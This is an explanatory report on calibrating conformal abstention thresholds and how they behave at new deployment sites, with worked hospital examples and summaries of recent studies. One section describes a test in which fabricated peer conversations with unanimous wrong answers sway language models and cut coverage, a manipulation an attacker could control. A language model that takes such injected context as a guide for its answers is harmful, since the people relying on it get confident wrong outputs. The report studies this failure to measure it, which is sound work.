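# Calibrating Abstention Thresholds When Every Deployment Site Is New

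## What does a conformal abstention threshold promise?

An abstention threshold is the cut-off that decides whether an automated system answers a question itself or passes it to someone else. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Chow studied how a classifier's error rate falls as it rejects more of its inputs. The best rule is to reject any input whose most likely answer has a probability below the cut-off. This rule requires the true probabilities, which nobody has. A neural network outputs numbers that look like probabilities but may be far off, so a cut-off of 90% does not mean that nine in ten of the answers above it are right. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, instead sets the cut-off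 from the model's record on labelled examples, and comes with a proof about how often the result will be wrong.

Suppose a hospital runs a classifier that outputs a probability of pneumonia for each chest X-ray. The hospital wants the system to report "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" when that is safe and to refer the image to a radiologist otherwise. The hospital is one *site*, meaning a place or population with its own patients, scanners and diagnostic habits, and so its own distribution of data. It will tolerate an error rate of 10%, the *target error* α. The denominator of that error rate matters a good deal.

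### Setting the threshold from labelled cases

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, which takes four steps.

1. Collect n labelled X-rays that played no part in training the classifier. These are the *calibration data*.
2. Give each one a *score*, a number that measures how badly the true answer fits the classifier's prediction. A common choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true answer, so a higher score means a worse fit.
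3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the *threshold*. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new X-ray, score every possible answer and keep those at or below the threshold. The answers that remain form the *prediction set*.

Suppose the hospital has 19 calibration images with these scores:

0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.36, 0.43, 0.51, 0.62, 0.74, 0.91

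With α = 0.1 the formula gives ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.74. If the classifier gives a new image a 90% probability of pneumonia, "pneumonia" scores 0.10 and stays, while "no pneumonia" scores 0.90 and drops out. For an image at 60%, the two scores are 0.40 and 0.60, so both answers stay.

### Why the threshold works

The guarantee concerns *coverage*, the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer. The proof starts with the new patient's score for the correct diagnosis, which nobody knows yet. The prediction set contains the correct diagnosis exactly when this score is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score. If no two scores tie, that happens exactly when the new score is among the 18 smallest of all 20 scores, counting the 19 calibration scores and the new one.

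This is where *exchangeability* enters. The 20 examples are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If they are, nothing sets the last patient apart from the other 19 except the place in the queue, and the new score is as likely to be the smallest of the 20 as the largest or anything in between. Each rank has probability 1/20, so the set contains the correct diagnosis with probability 18/20, or 90%. For any n large enough to give a finite threshold,

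P(the set contains the true answer) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ / (n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

The same expression never exceeds 1 − α + 1/(n+1), so with a few hundred calibration images coverage sits almost exactly at the target.

This argument holds for any classifier and any distribution, provided the scores are exchangeable. Independent draws from one fixed population satisfy this condition, and so do records drawn without replacement from a single archive. A patient at a different hospital, with a different scanner and a different mix of illnesses, breaks it. The new score no longer has an equal chance of landing at each rank, so the proof no longer applies. Pooling data does not automatically help. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) gives the example of children sampled classroom by classroom, where pupils in the same room may resemble one another more than they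 resemble a child from a new room. X-rays grouped by hospital have the same structure.

A finite threshold also requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples. With fewer, the formula in step 3 points past the last score on the list, so the threshold becomes infinite and no answer is excluded, whatever the image looks like. The result is a *full set*, which has 100% coverage but is useless because it contains every answer. A target of 10% requires at least 9 calibration examples, 5% requires 19 and 1% requires 99. The hospital's 19 scores are just enough for a 5% target, with the threshold at 0.91, and losing a single example would make it infinite. The reason is clear from how Lee and colleagues write the threshold, as the 1 − α quantile of the n calibration scores together with one extra score placed at infinity. The extra score stands in for the new patient, whose score could be arbitrarily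 bad.

### From a set of answers to a decision

A set of answers is not yet a decision. The usual rule is to act if exactly one answer remains and to abstain otherwise. The hospital would report the image at 90% and refer the one at 60%. The robot planner KnowNo works on the same rule and asks a person for help when more than one option remains. With two possible answers and the score used here, the rule reduces to a cut-off on the classifier's confidence: the less likely answer drops out only when the more likely one has a probability above 0.74. (Confidence runs in the opposite direction to the score, since higher confidence means a better fit.)

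Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues state this rule formally for two-answer problems. They call a set that holds both answers an ambiguity rejection, and an empty set a novelty rejection because no known answer fits the input. The second label can mislead when the scores come from probabilities. If the hospital relaxed its target to 25%, the threshold would fall to the 15th score, 0.43, and an image at 55% would keep neither answer, because its scores are 0.45 and 0.55, even though the image is plainly ambiguous. The novelty reading suits a score like the distance to the nearest example with the same label, which the paper uses in one experiment, since a strange input can lie far from both classes. Two probabilities that must add up to one can't both be low, so a badly distorted X-ray may well come out at 95% for pneumonia, and the system will then act on it.

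Requiring exactly one answer can be too strict when a problem has many possible answers. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a looser version in which the user sets the largest answer set that would still be useful and the system abstains on anything bigger. The paper also notes that the coverage bound does not guarantee that the sets are informative. A system could ignore the X-ray, return both answers for a random 90% of patients and an empty set for the other 10%, and have exactly 90% coverage with an *answer rate* (the share of inputs on which it acts) of zero.

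How often a valid threshold leaves a single answer therefore depends on the score. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that if the scores do not rank inputs by how badly the model errs on them, the sets will be valid but useless. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) constructs a score specifically to produce single answers. It often cuts the share of sets that do not hold exactly one answer by a large fraction, such as 20%, while the average set grows only slightly. On a dataset of 1,055 chemical compounds, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that their nearest-neighbour score gave a single answer for at most about 40% of inputs at any target error, so no choice of α would have brought abstention below about 60%.

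### Three error rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 patients and the threshold performs exactly as the theory says, with prediction sets that miss the correct diagnosis for 100 of them. Suppose also that 800 of the sets contain both possible diagnoses. The system refers those 800 patients and acts on the other 200. A set with both diagnoses cannot miss, so all 100 misses are among the 200 patients the system acted on.

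Coverage is 90%, as intended. The *overall error rate*, which counts wrong actions as a share of all inputs and treats an abstention as no error, is 10%. The *selective risk*, which counts wrong actions as a share of the inputs on which the system acted, is 50%. Half of the reports that leave the system are wrong, and no guarantee has failed. The two rates differ by a simple factor:

selective risk = overall error rate / answer rate.

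At an answer rate of 80%, the same 100 mistakes would give a selective risk of 12.5%. Papers on abstention often use "coverage" for what this report calls the answer rate, so readers can easily mistake a guarantee about one quantity for a guarantee about another.

Coverage does keep the overall error rate in check. The system can act wrongly only if the set has missed the true answer, so the overall error rate can never exceed the miss rate. It can be lower, because an empty set counts as a miss but leads to a referral. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues turn this bookkeeping into a formula for selective risk in two-answer problems:

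selective risk = (α − share of empty sets) / share of single-answer sets.

The estimate is practical because the two shares can be measured without labels. If 1,000 new X-rays produce 40 empty sets and 300 single answers at α = 0.1, the estimated error rate among the single answers is (100 − 40)/300, or 20%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also show that several earlier papers got this quantity wrong. The formula is exact only when the system receives each true answer before the next case. In split conformal prediction, the miss rate varies with the calibration data, so the estimate must allow for that variation. The estimate also requires exchangeability, so if a hospital's true miss rate is 25%, using 10% in the formula makes the estimate too low.

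### Conformal risk control

Missing the true answer is one kind of mistake, and often not the one that matters. In a scan with a tumour, the concern may be the fraction of tumour pixels that the system leaves out. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss, meaning any number that measures how bad an output is, provided it meets two main conditions. The loss must have an upper limit B, and it must never rise as the threshold λ loosens and the system becomes more cautious. (The most cautious setting must also meet the target.) Write R̂(λ) for the average loss on the n calibration examples at threshold λ. The method picks the smallest λ for which

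n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α,

and under exchangeability the expected loss on the next example is then at most α.

The term B/(n+1) is what the unseen example would add to the average loss if its loss were the worst possible. If the average of all n+1 losses is at most α in that case, it is at most α whatever the new example's actual loss is, and exchangeability makes the new example a random pick from the n+1. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to split conformal prediction. For the hospital's 19 scores, it requires (misses + 1)/20 ≤ 0.1, which allows one miss, and the smallest threshold with only one miss is again 0.74.

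In their tumour example, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 images of gut polyps with a target of 10% missed pixels. Over 1,000 random splits, the average miss rate on the held-out images was 9.87%, just under the target, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) keeps the same assumptions and gives a construction that improves on any valid way of choosing λ, so λ can still be chosen somewhat less conservatively.

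For abstention, the natural loss is 1 if the system acts and is wrong, and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the overall error rate. Suppose the system acts on its top answer unless the runner-up also scores within λ. Loosening λ can then only turn actions into abstentions, so the loss never rises. (The system has to act on the top answer even when no answer scores within λ. If it abstained in that case, loosening λ could turn a harmless abstention into a wrong action.) With 199 calibration X-rays and a 10% target, the formula permits 19 wrong actions, regardless of how many times the system acts. A threshold can therefore qualify even if the system acts on only 40 of the 199 images and gets 19 of them, almost half, wrong.

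### Learn then Test

The same formula is not safe to use with selective risk, which can rise as the system becomes more cautious. Suppose the system acts on 40 calibration X-rays and gets 4 wrong, a selective risk of 10%. If a stricter rule removes 20 that it got right, the 4 mistakes are spread over 20 actions and selective risk doubles to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that can rise in this way, the expected loss under their method can be arbitrarily close to the maximum, B. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains why by splitting the original proof into two steps. If the loss never rises as the system becomes more cautious, the chosen threshold is stable when one example is removed from the data, and this stability gives the guarantee. Other losses would need a separate argument for stability.

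Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, take another route and treat the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate λ the starting assumption is that its true risk R(λ) exceeds α. The calibration data yield a p-value, which measures how surprising the observed errors would be if that were so, and the method certifies λ only if the p-value is small. For a loss between 0 and 1, a simple choice from Angelopoulos and Bates is

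p(λ) = exp(−2n(α − R̂(λ))²) when R̂(λ) < α, and 1 otherwise.

The certified threshold λ̂ then satisfies

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration data and the user picks δ, often 10%.

Testing many thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. One remedy is to fix the order of the tests beforehand, usually from the most promising threshold to the least, and stop at the first failure. A bad threshold can then be accepted only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ, however many thresholds there are.

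For selective risk, the test uses only the calibration cases on which the system would act. The score here is the classifier's confidence, so the direction is reversed and the system acts when confidence is above λ. With α and δ both at 10%, a cut-off passes the binomial test if the system acts on 22 calibration X-rays without a mistake, or on 38 with one mistake. On 200 it may make up to 14 mistakes, an observed error of 7%. The gap between 7% and 10% allows for chance variation in the calibration sample, and it shrinks as data accumulate.

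Few cases pass the strictest cut-offs, and a test on a handful of cases almost always fails. In an experiment on the ImageNet photograph collection, with 5,000 calibration images and a 15% target, Angelopoulos and colleagues ignored every cut-off that fewer than 25 images passed. Sometimes no candidate passes the test at all. The method then returns no threshold, and a cautious operator has to let the system abstain on everything. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, ran tests of this type on six language models and eight datasets. At strict error targets, the most successful of three statistical bounds certified a threshold in only 80 of 716 configurations. Kotte calls the procedure conformal risk control, but its guarantee is the Learn-then-Test kind and applies to selective risk.

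| Method | What it holds at or below α | Kind of guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Rate at which sets miss the true answer, and so the overall error rate | Average over calibration draws | Exchangeability |
| Conformal risk control, with a loss of 1 for a wrong action | Overall error rate | Average over calibration draws | Exchangeability; a bounded loss that never rises as the threshold loosens |
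| Learn then Test, on the cases where the system acts | Selective risk | Holds for at least 1 − δ of calibration draws | Independent draws from one distribution; may certify no threshold |

### What the averages leave open

The 90% from split conformal prediction is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. The hospital calibrates only once, and the true coverage of its threshold will be somewhat above or below 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates show that, for continuous scores, the coverage of a given threshold follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For 1,000 calibration examples and a 10% target, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. For the 19 X-rays above, the same formula gives a 42% chance that the true coverage is below 90%, and about an 8% chance that it is below 80%. Learn then Test limits the chance of a shortfall directly,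 through δ. In split conformal prediction, the likely size of a shortfall depends on the size of the calibration set, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes.

The guarantee is an average over patients, no matter how much calibration data there is. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population with two groups, one with 90% of the people and the other with 10%. If the prediction sets always contain the true answer for the first group and never for the second, coverage is 90% and the guarantee holds. A doctor would like 90% coverage for the patient in the room, given everything visible on that patient's X-ray. No method can guarantee this without further assumptions and still be useful in general. Lee and colleagues cite proofs that when the inputs vary continuously and the answer is a number, any interval with such a guarantee must be infinitely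 wide.

An operator can at least check for the worst cases by measuring coverage separately for each group that matters and for each size of prediction set, as Angelopoulos and Bates recommend. The second check is relevant to abstention because the miss rate among sets with exactly one answer is the selective risk. Both checks need labelled cases from the population that the system will serve. If a second hospital treats only the kind of patients who made up the 10% missed at the first, the first hospital's threshold will miss every one of them, even though its coverage in calibration was 90%.

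## What happens to a fixed threshold at a new site?

Suppose the hospital passes its pneumonia classifier to a second hospital, which keeps the threshold of 0.74. The second hospital can't infer its coverage from the first hospital's calibration data unless there is a limit on how much the score distribution can differ between the two.

Suppose the system at the first hospital acts on 800 of every 1,000 patients and gets 100 of them wrong. Coverage is then 90% and selective risk is 12.5%. The second hospital has an older scanner that produces blurrier images, and the classifier's top diagnosis is wrong for 300 of every 1,000 patients, twice as many as at the first. If the classifier stays just as confident, the system still acts on 800 patients but gets 240 wrong. Coverage drops to 76% and selective risk rises to 30%. If the classifier is less confident on the blurrier images, the system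 might act on only 400 patients and get 50 wrong. Selective risk is still 12.5% and coverage rises to 95%, but the radiologists now receive 600 referrals instead of 200.

The classifier is equally inaccurate in both cases. The outcome depends on whether its confidence scores fall on the images it now gets wrong. If they do, it refers more images, and the longer queue is obvious within days. If they stay high, the mix of reports and referrals looks the same as before, and the problem can be detected only by checking against the true diagnoses.

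### One model, one shift, two scores

*Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) isolated the effect of the score by calibrating two scores for 90% coverage with the same rule-based classifier on seven benchmark datasets. It then added random noise to every feature of the test data. When the noise was as large as each feature's standard deviation, accuracy fell to 50.2%.

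With the usual probability-based score, coverage fell to 55.0%, while the average set still held only 1.09 answers. The other score was based on plausibility, which, unlike the scores, is higher when an answer fits better. An answer's plausibility is the evidence for that answer plus all the evidence that the model cannot assign to any answer. This unassigned evidence grows when an input lies outside the range of the training data, so every answer becomes more plausible and fewer are excluded. The average set grew from 1.35 to 4.10 answers, and coverage fell only to 77.3%.

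Even the better score missed its target by about 13 points, and a set of four answers is little help to someone who needs a single answer. Plausibility's advantage over the usual score also shrank to 3 points in a milder test, with coverage of 69.7% against 66.7%. In that test, the model was trained on cases from the lower half of one feature's range and tested on cases from the upper half, without seeing the feature itself.

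### Confident and wrong

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease using the records of 400 patients in Vellore, India. Eniolade set the thresholds on 60 of these patients, aiming for 90% coverage, then tested them unchanged on 61 other patients from Vellore and 97 patients from a hospital in Boston. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported coverage and set sizes.

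| Classifier | Coverage, Vellore | Coverage, Boston | Single answers, Boston | Empty sets, Boston | Share of single answers that were wrong, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.803 | 0.237 | 100% | 0% | 76% |
| Random forest | 0.967 | 0.206 | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.967 | 0.227 | 47% | 53% | 52% |
| Support vector machine | 0.918 | 0.216 | 94% | 6% | 77% |
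| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.247 | 99% | 1% | 75% |

No classifier gave any Boston patient a set with both answers, which is the usual way to mark a case as ambiguous. Three of them gave a single answer to at least 94% of patients and were wrong about three-quarters of the time. Logistic regression had a coverage of 0.237, exactly the share of Boston patients who had the disease and the same coverage a model would get by diagnosing it in everyone.

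XGBoost returned empty sets, and so abstained, for more than half of the patients, and it was wrong on about half of the rest. A classifier that is almost perfect on its calibration data has very low scores there, which can make the threshold so low that some sets are empty.

The Boston records were an unusually hard test. They come from a demonstration dataset for trying out software, and 7 of the 24 measurements that the classifiers use were missing. Eniolade filled in each one with a typical value from Vellore, the same for every patient. The classifiers' AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one, fell from 1.00 to between 0.48 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The study shows that a threshold can fail without any visible sign, but it does not estimate how often one would fail in a working clinic, so Eniolade presents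 it as a stress test.

*A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* reports a smaller shortfall in assigning pancreatic tumours from a separate cohort to subtypes. Four conformal procedures targeted 95% coverage but reached at most about 85%, and nearly all their prediction sets contained a single subtype.

### Safe because it abstains

Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026), in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, used gene activity in blood to predict which sepsis patients would die. Their four cohorts came from different institutions and together included 936 patients, 248 of whom died. In each round they trained and calibrated a logistic regression on three cohorts and tested it on the fourth, with a target coverage of 90%. A model that used 7,660 separate genes had an average coverage of 56.4%.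 When they condensed the same measurements into 50 pathway scores, each for a group of genes that work together, coverage was 91.0%.

The pathway model was barely better than the gene model at predicting who would die, with an AUROC of 0.563 against 0.548, and both are close to chance. Shukla and colleagues count a set with both outcomes as an abstention, and such a set always contains the true outcome, so a model can keep its miss rate low by abstaining often. In the average cohort, about 28% of patients died. If the pathway model's single answers were no better than always predicting survival, about 28% of them would be wrong. By a rough calculation, to miss the true outcome for only 9% of all patients, the model could then give single answers for at most about a third of them (0.09/0.28) and would have to abstain on at least about two thirds.

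The predicted probabilities are consistent with this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so a model that outputs 50% for every patient scores 0.25. The pathway model scored 0.256. The gene model scored 0.578, which requires many confident mistakes. The pathway model therefore probably reached its coverage by rarely giving a definite prediction, which is much safer than the gene model's behaviour but of little use to a doctor. The figures are also uncertain, because two of the four cohorts had only 51 and 35 patients. In the smallest, which had 9 deaths, each patient changes coverage by almost 3 percentage points.

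A threshold set on hard questions can also be too strict for easier ones. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calibrated small language models separately on two question sets, with a target selective risk of 10%. On ARC Challenge, which has four-option science questions, Qwen3-4B answered 84.9% and Gemma-3-4B 29.4%. On MMLU-Pro, which is harder and has ten options per question, models of this size were too weak to answer more than a trivial number of questions while meeting the target. A threshold calibrated on MMLU-Pro and kept for ARC could therefore make a model refuse many questions it could have answered within the target.

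A fixed threshold sometimes still works when the data change. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cut the number of frames a model saw of each video from 18 to 6. At nearly the same confidence cut-off, selective risk hardly changed (9.4% and 9.3%), while the answer rate fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. An operator would want the model to answer less often when it has less information. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on one collection of long factual answers kept the error rate broadly near its target on another. Neither result came with a guarantee that the threshold would hold.

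### Ranking cases and setting the cut-off

A score has to rank risky cases above safe ones, and a given value has to indicate the same level of risk at every site. *SIEVES* (2026), a paper on answering questions about images, points out that common measures of selective prediction test only the ranking. A score may rank answers well at a new site while the old threshold lets through far too many errors.

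Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, studied a similar problem in chemistry, where a new scaffold (the ring framework at a molecule's core) takes the place of a new site. Their model predicted lipophilicity, how readily a compound dissolves in fats, as an interval with a 90% coverage target. They changed only the calibration data, keeping the model and the pool of test molecules fixed. Coverage was 84.1% when the calibration molecules shared scaffolds with the training set, and 90.4% when they had new scaffolds, as the test molecules did. The source of the calibration data therefore explains the shortfall. The typical error was 19% larger on new scaffolds than on a random split of the same dataset, but the scores did not rise with the errors, and the intervals were slightly narrower (2.67 against 2.81).

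Recalibration corrected the intervals on average but did not change their ranking by width. The method widens every interval by the same amount, so a rule that sets aside the widest 20% picks the same molecules before and after calibration. Interval width was more closely correlated with how much the labels of similar training molecules varied (a rank correlation of 0.309) than with how novel the molecule was (0.184). Errors, however, were more closely correlated with novelty (0.220) than with label variation (0.156). So some of the system's abstentions were on the wrong molecules, and a better threshold could not change that.

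On a second task, predicting whether a compound crosses the blood–brain barrier, coverage was 94.5% even with calibration data from the old scaffolds. The model's probabilities were more accurate on the new scaffolds than in a random split, with a Brier score of 0.065 against 0.091, which shows that new sites can be easier as well as harder.

### What can change between two sites

Scores can move for several reasons, and a repair that suits one may be useless for another.

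| Kind of change | What changes | What stays the same | Example at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which inputs occur | How likely each answer is for a given input | More elderly patients, but the same image carries the same risk of pneumonia |
| Label shift | How often each answer is true | What the inputs look like for each answer | An outbreak doubles the share of patients with pneumonia |
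| Changed input-answer relation | Which answer is right for a given input | Possibly the inputs | The radiologists use a stricter definition of pneumonia |
| Score-mechanism shift | The score that the model gives to the same input and answer | The input and its true answer | The model also reads a colleague's wrong guess |

*KMM-CP* (2026) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the inputs X while the distribution of the answer Y given X stays fixed. This kind of shift has received the most attention because unlabelled data, such as X-rays from the second hospital, are enough to show what has changed. Unlabelled X-rays would not reveal a stricter definition of pneumonia, because the images could look exactly the same.

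Real sites usually mix these changes. In the kidney study, 62.5% of the Vellore patients had the disease but only 23.7% of the Boston patients did, though this apparent label shift can't be the main reason coverage fell to 0.206 in Boston. The random forest missed only 2 of its 61 test patients in Vellore. Even if both missed patients were healthy, the same miss rates with Boston's mix of sick and healthy patients would give a coverage of about 0.93. The missing measurements changed the inputs for both sick and healthy patients. The Boston labels also came from a formula based on a blood test, so they may not match the diagnoses made in Vellore.

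Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, describe a combined shift of this kind. Their results show that a threshold can fail at a new site even when it produces large prediction sets. Their classifiers graded eye damage from diabetes on a five-step scale. The camera changed between the calibration images and those from a new clinic, and the share of severe cases rose from about 5% to 18%. With a 95% target and a standard score, one classifier's sets held 2.89 grades on average but left out the correct grade in a quarter of the severe cases. A score that allowed only runs of adjacent grades raised coverage of severe cases to 94.5%, with 3.03 grades per set. On images from a third source, another classifier with a 90% target covered only 63.2% of cases with the standard score and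 67.6% with the adjacent-grade score.

### The same question with a different score

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that coverage can change even when the kind of question does not. They calibrated four open language models on multiple-choice questions, with each model answering alone and a 90% coverage target. They then gave the models the same kind of questions along with a made-up conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, and coverage fell to 73.9%. When the other models in the conversation all gave the correct answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

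Hu and Su call this a score-mechanism shift, meaning a change in the distribution of the score for a given input, caused by something in the context. They also give an exact account of the loss:

coverage lost = share of questions whose true answer leaves the set − share whose true answer enters it.

In one run, wrong peers pushed the true answer out of the set for 19.8% of questions and brought it in for 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 points. A change in score counts only if it crosses the threshold. For example, a true answer whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.60 stays in the set when the threshold is 0.74.

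Coverage depended more on how far the peers moved a model than on its initial confidence. On their own, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer almost the same average probability, 0.743 and 0.753. Under peer pressure, that probability fell by 0.151 for Gemma and by 0.747 for Qwen. With a separate threshold for each model, Gemma's coverage stayed at 90% and Qwen's fell to 61%.

Both kinds of failure appeared here too. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and let the combined system act only when it gave a single answer. Under pressure, its answer rate fell from 44.6% to 9.2%, so it passed most questions to a person. When the peers turned its top answer from right to wrong, it acted on the wrong answer 12.1% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger single model, did so 71.4% of the time, although it had been the most confident of the tested models before any pressure.

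Hu and Su treat the question alone as the input because the operator calibrates on questions and the guarantee is about questions. They accept that this would be an ordinary covariate shift if the conversation were counted as part of the input. Their more practical reason for excluding it is that an attacker who writes the conversation can change it at any time, so the operator has no stable distribution of conversations to measure.

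### Averages over many hospitals

An operator who checks only the coverage pooled across sites can miss these failures. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example with two hospitals and two groups of patients. Coverage at the first hospital is 80% for one group and 100% for the other, and the second hospital has the reverse. With equal numbers of patients in each group at each hospital, pooled coverage is exactly 90% in each group, although neither hospital has 90% coverage in either group.

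They also looked for this effect in eICU, a database of intensive-care stays, using 106,488 records from 82 hospitals to predict deaths. They calibrated and tested on different hospitals. They compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement on record, and measured how far coverage in the worse-served group was from 90%. When they pooled the test hospitals, separate thresholds reduced this gap by 1.91 points for logistic regression and 1.17 points for a small neural network. When they averaged the gaps within each hospital instead, the reductions were 0.45 and 0.04 points. Most of the apparent gain in the pooled results came from hospitals with too little coverage cancelling out hospitals with too much.

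Pooling over outcomes hid a larger problem, which was low coverage among patients who died. With XGBoost and separate thresholds, overall coverage was 89.5%, but the prediction set included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Overall coverage was high because most patients survived, so it would fall under a label shift toward more deaths. If one patient in ten dies, these numbers imply about 98% coverage among survivors. At a hospital where three in ten die and nothing else differs, overall coverage would be about 73%. You et al. raised coverage of deaths to 90.8% by calibrating separately for each outcome and level of predicted risk, but the system then returned both outcomes for 63.7% of patients.

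## How much abstention is unavoidable at a harder site?

The classifier's 30% error rate at the second hospital is that site's *base risk* μ, the model's error rate if it never abstains. If the hospital wants a selective risk of at most 10%, it can't let this model diagnose everyone. A short calculation gives the smallest share of patients the hospital has to refer, no matter how good the method for choosing them is.

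### Deriving the minimum

Kotte derives this *minimum abstention* from the law of total expectation, which splits an average over a population into the averages of its parts. Suppose each answer has a loss between 0 and 1 (for a diagnosis, 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right), and write A for the share of inputs on which the system abstains. Then

μ = (1 − A) × (average loss on the answered inputs) + A × (average loss the declined inputs would have had).

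The first average is the selective risk, which has to be at most α. The second is at most 1, because no single loss is larger. So

μ ≤ (1 − A) × α + A × 1.

The right-hand side equals α + A(1 − α), and solving for A gives

A ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

If μ is at or below α, the minimum is zero. Kotte's paper is a single-author preprint, but readers can check these lines themselves. They don't depend on scores, thresholds or the amount of calibration data, so the bound holds even for a rule with access to the true answers.

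Suppose the model came to the second hospital from a clinic where its base risk was 5%. With a 10% target, the clinic could let it diagnose everyone. At the second hospital, the minimum abstention rate is (0.30 − 0.10)/0.90, or 22%. If the system refers 222 of every 1,000 patients and would have been wrong about all of them, 78 errors remain among 778 reports, which is 10%. Tightening the target to 1% raises the minimum only to 29%. The minimum never exceeds the base risk, because a rule that could spot every error could meet any target by declining only those cases.

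### Perfect scores and useless scores

With right-or-wrong losses, a system can reach the minimum if its scores rank every wrong answer as riskier than every right one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses a bound that gives the same figure in a different way. If a model has accuracy a and answers a share c of its inputs, where c is larger than a, its accuracy on those answers is at most a/c. With a = 0.7 and a required accuracy of 0.9, c can be at most 0.78.

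At the other extreme, the scores carry no information about errors. Wherever the cut-off lies, 30% of the diagnoses for patients who pass it are wrong, so the only way to meet the target is to abstain on every patient. The same base risk and target can therefore require anything from 22% to 100% abstention, depending on the scores.

The second hospital's system was in this position when the classifier stayed confident on blurry images. It acted on 800 patients and got 240 wrong, so the 200 it referred were no riskier than the others. With a perfect ranking, the same number of referrals would have lowered selective risk to 12.5%. When the classifier was less confident on blurry images, the system reached 12.5%, but it referred 600 patients, or 60%. The minimum abstention for that selective risk is 20%, so the system's *excess abstention* (abstention beyond the minimum) was 40 percentage points.

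A target for the overall error rate is easier to meet. Even with useless scores, the hospital could let the system report on a random third of its patients. The system would then give wrong reports for 10% of all patients, although 30% of its reports would still be wrong.

### The reject option

Kotte presents the bound as a special case of older theory on classifiers with a reject option. In Chow's version, the threshold for rejection depends on how bad a rejection is relative to an error. If a referral is a fifth as bad as a wrong diagnosis, the best rule is to refer any patient whose diagnosis has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. This ratio is hard to state when the harms from errors and referrals are measured in different units, such as lives and staff hours. The alternative is to fix a maximum selective risk and look for the rule that answers the most inputs within that limit.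 Geifman and El-Yaniv did this for trained neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), using labelled examples to keep selective risk below the target with a chosen level of confidence.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that both versions lead to the same kind of rule. The rule orders inputs by their conditional risk, which for a diagnosis is the probability that the model is wrong given everything visible in the X-ray. With a selective-risk target, the model answers the lowest-risk inputs first and continues until the average risk of the answered inputs reaches the target. The score only has to put the inputs in the same order as the conditional risk does.

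Suppose 400 of the second hospital's 1,000 images are clear and the model is always right about them, while the other 600 are blurry and it is right about half of them. The base risk is still 30%. For a 10% target, the best rule answers all 400 clear images and a random 100 of the blurry ones, which gives 50 errors in 500 reports. It abstains on 50% of patients instead of 22%, and no score could do better, because nothing in a blurry image indicates whether the model is right about it. Because the model makes no errors on the clear images, the rule meets the target even though it gives 100 patients a diagnosis no better than a coin toss. An operator who objects to that needs a limit on the risk of each answer as well as on the average.

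*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies which combinations of selective risk and answer rate a learner can achieve. Rejecting every input trivially gives zero risk. The paper's main results concern problems without noise, where some rule available to the learner is always right. If the learner has a finite number of candidate rules, it can guarantee zero errors and still answer most inputs, and the share it rejects shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. For linear classifiers, of which there are infinitely many, the paper constructs a distribution that forces any learner with a zero-error guarantee to reject every input. Very strict targets can therefore be out of reach even when a perfect classifier exists.

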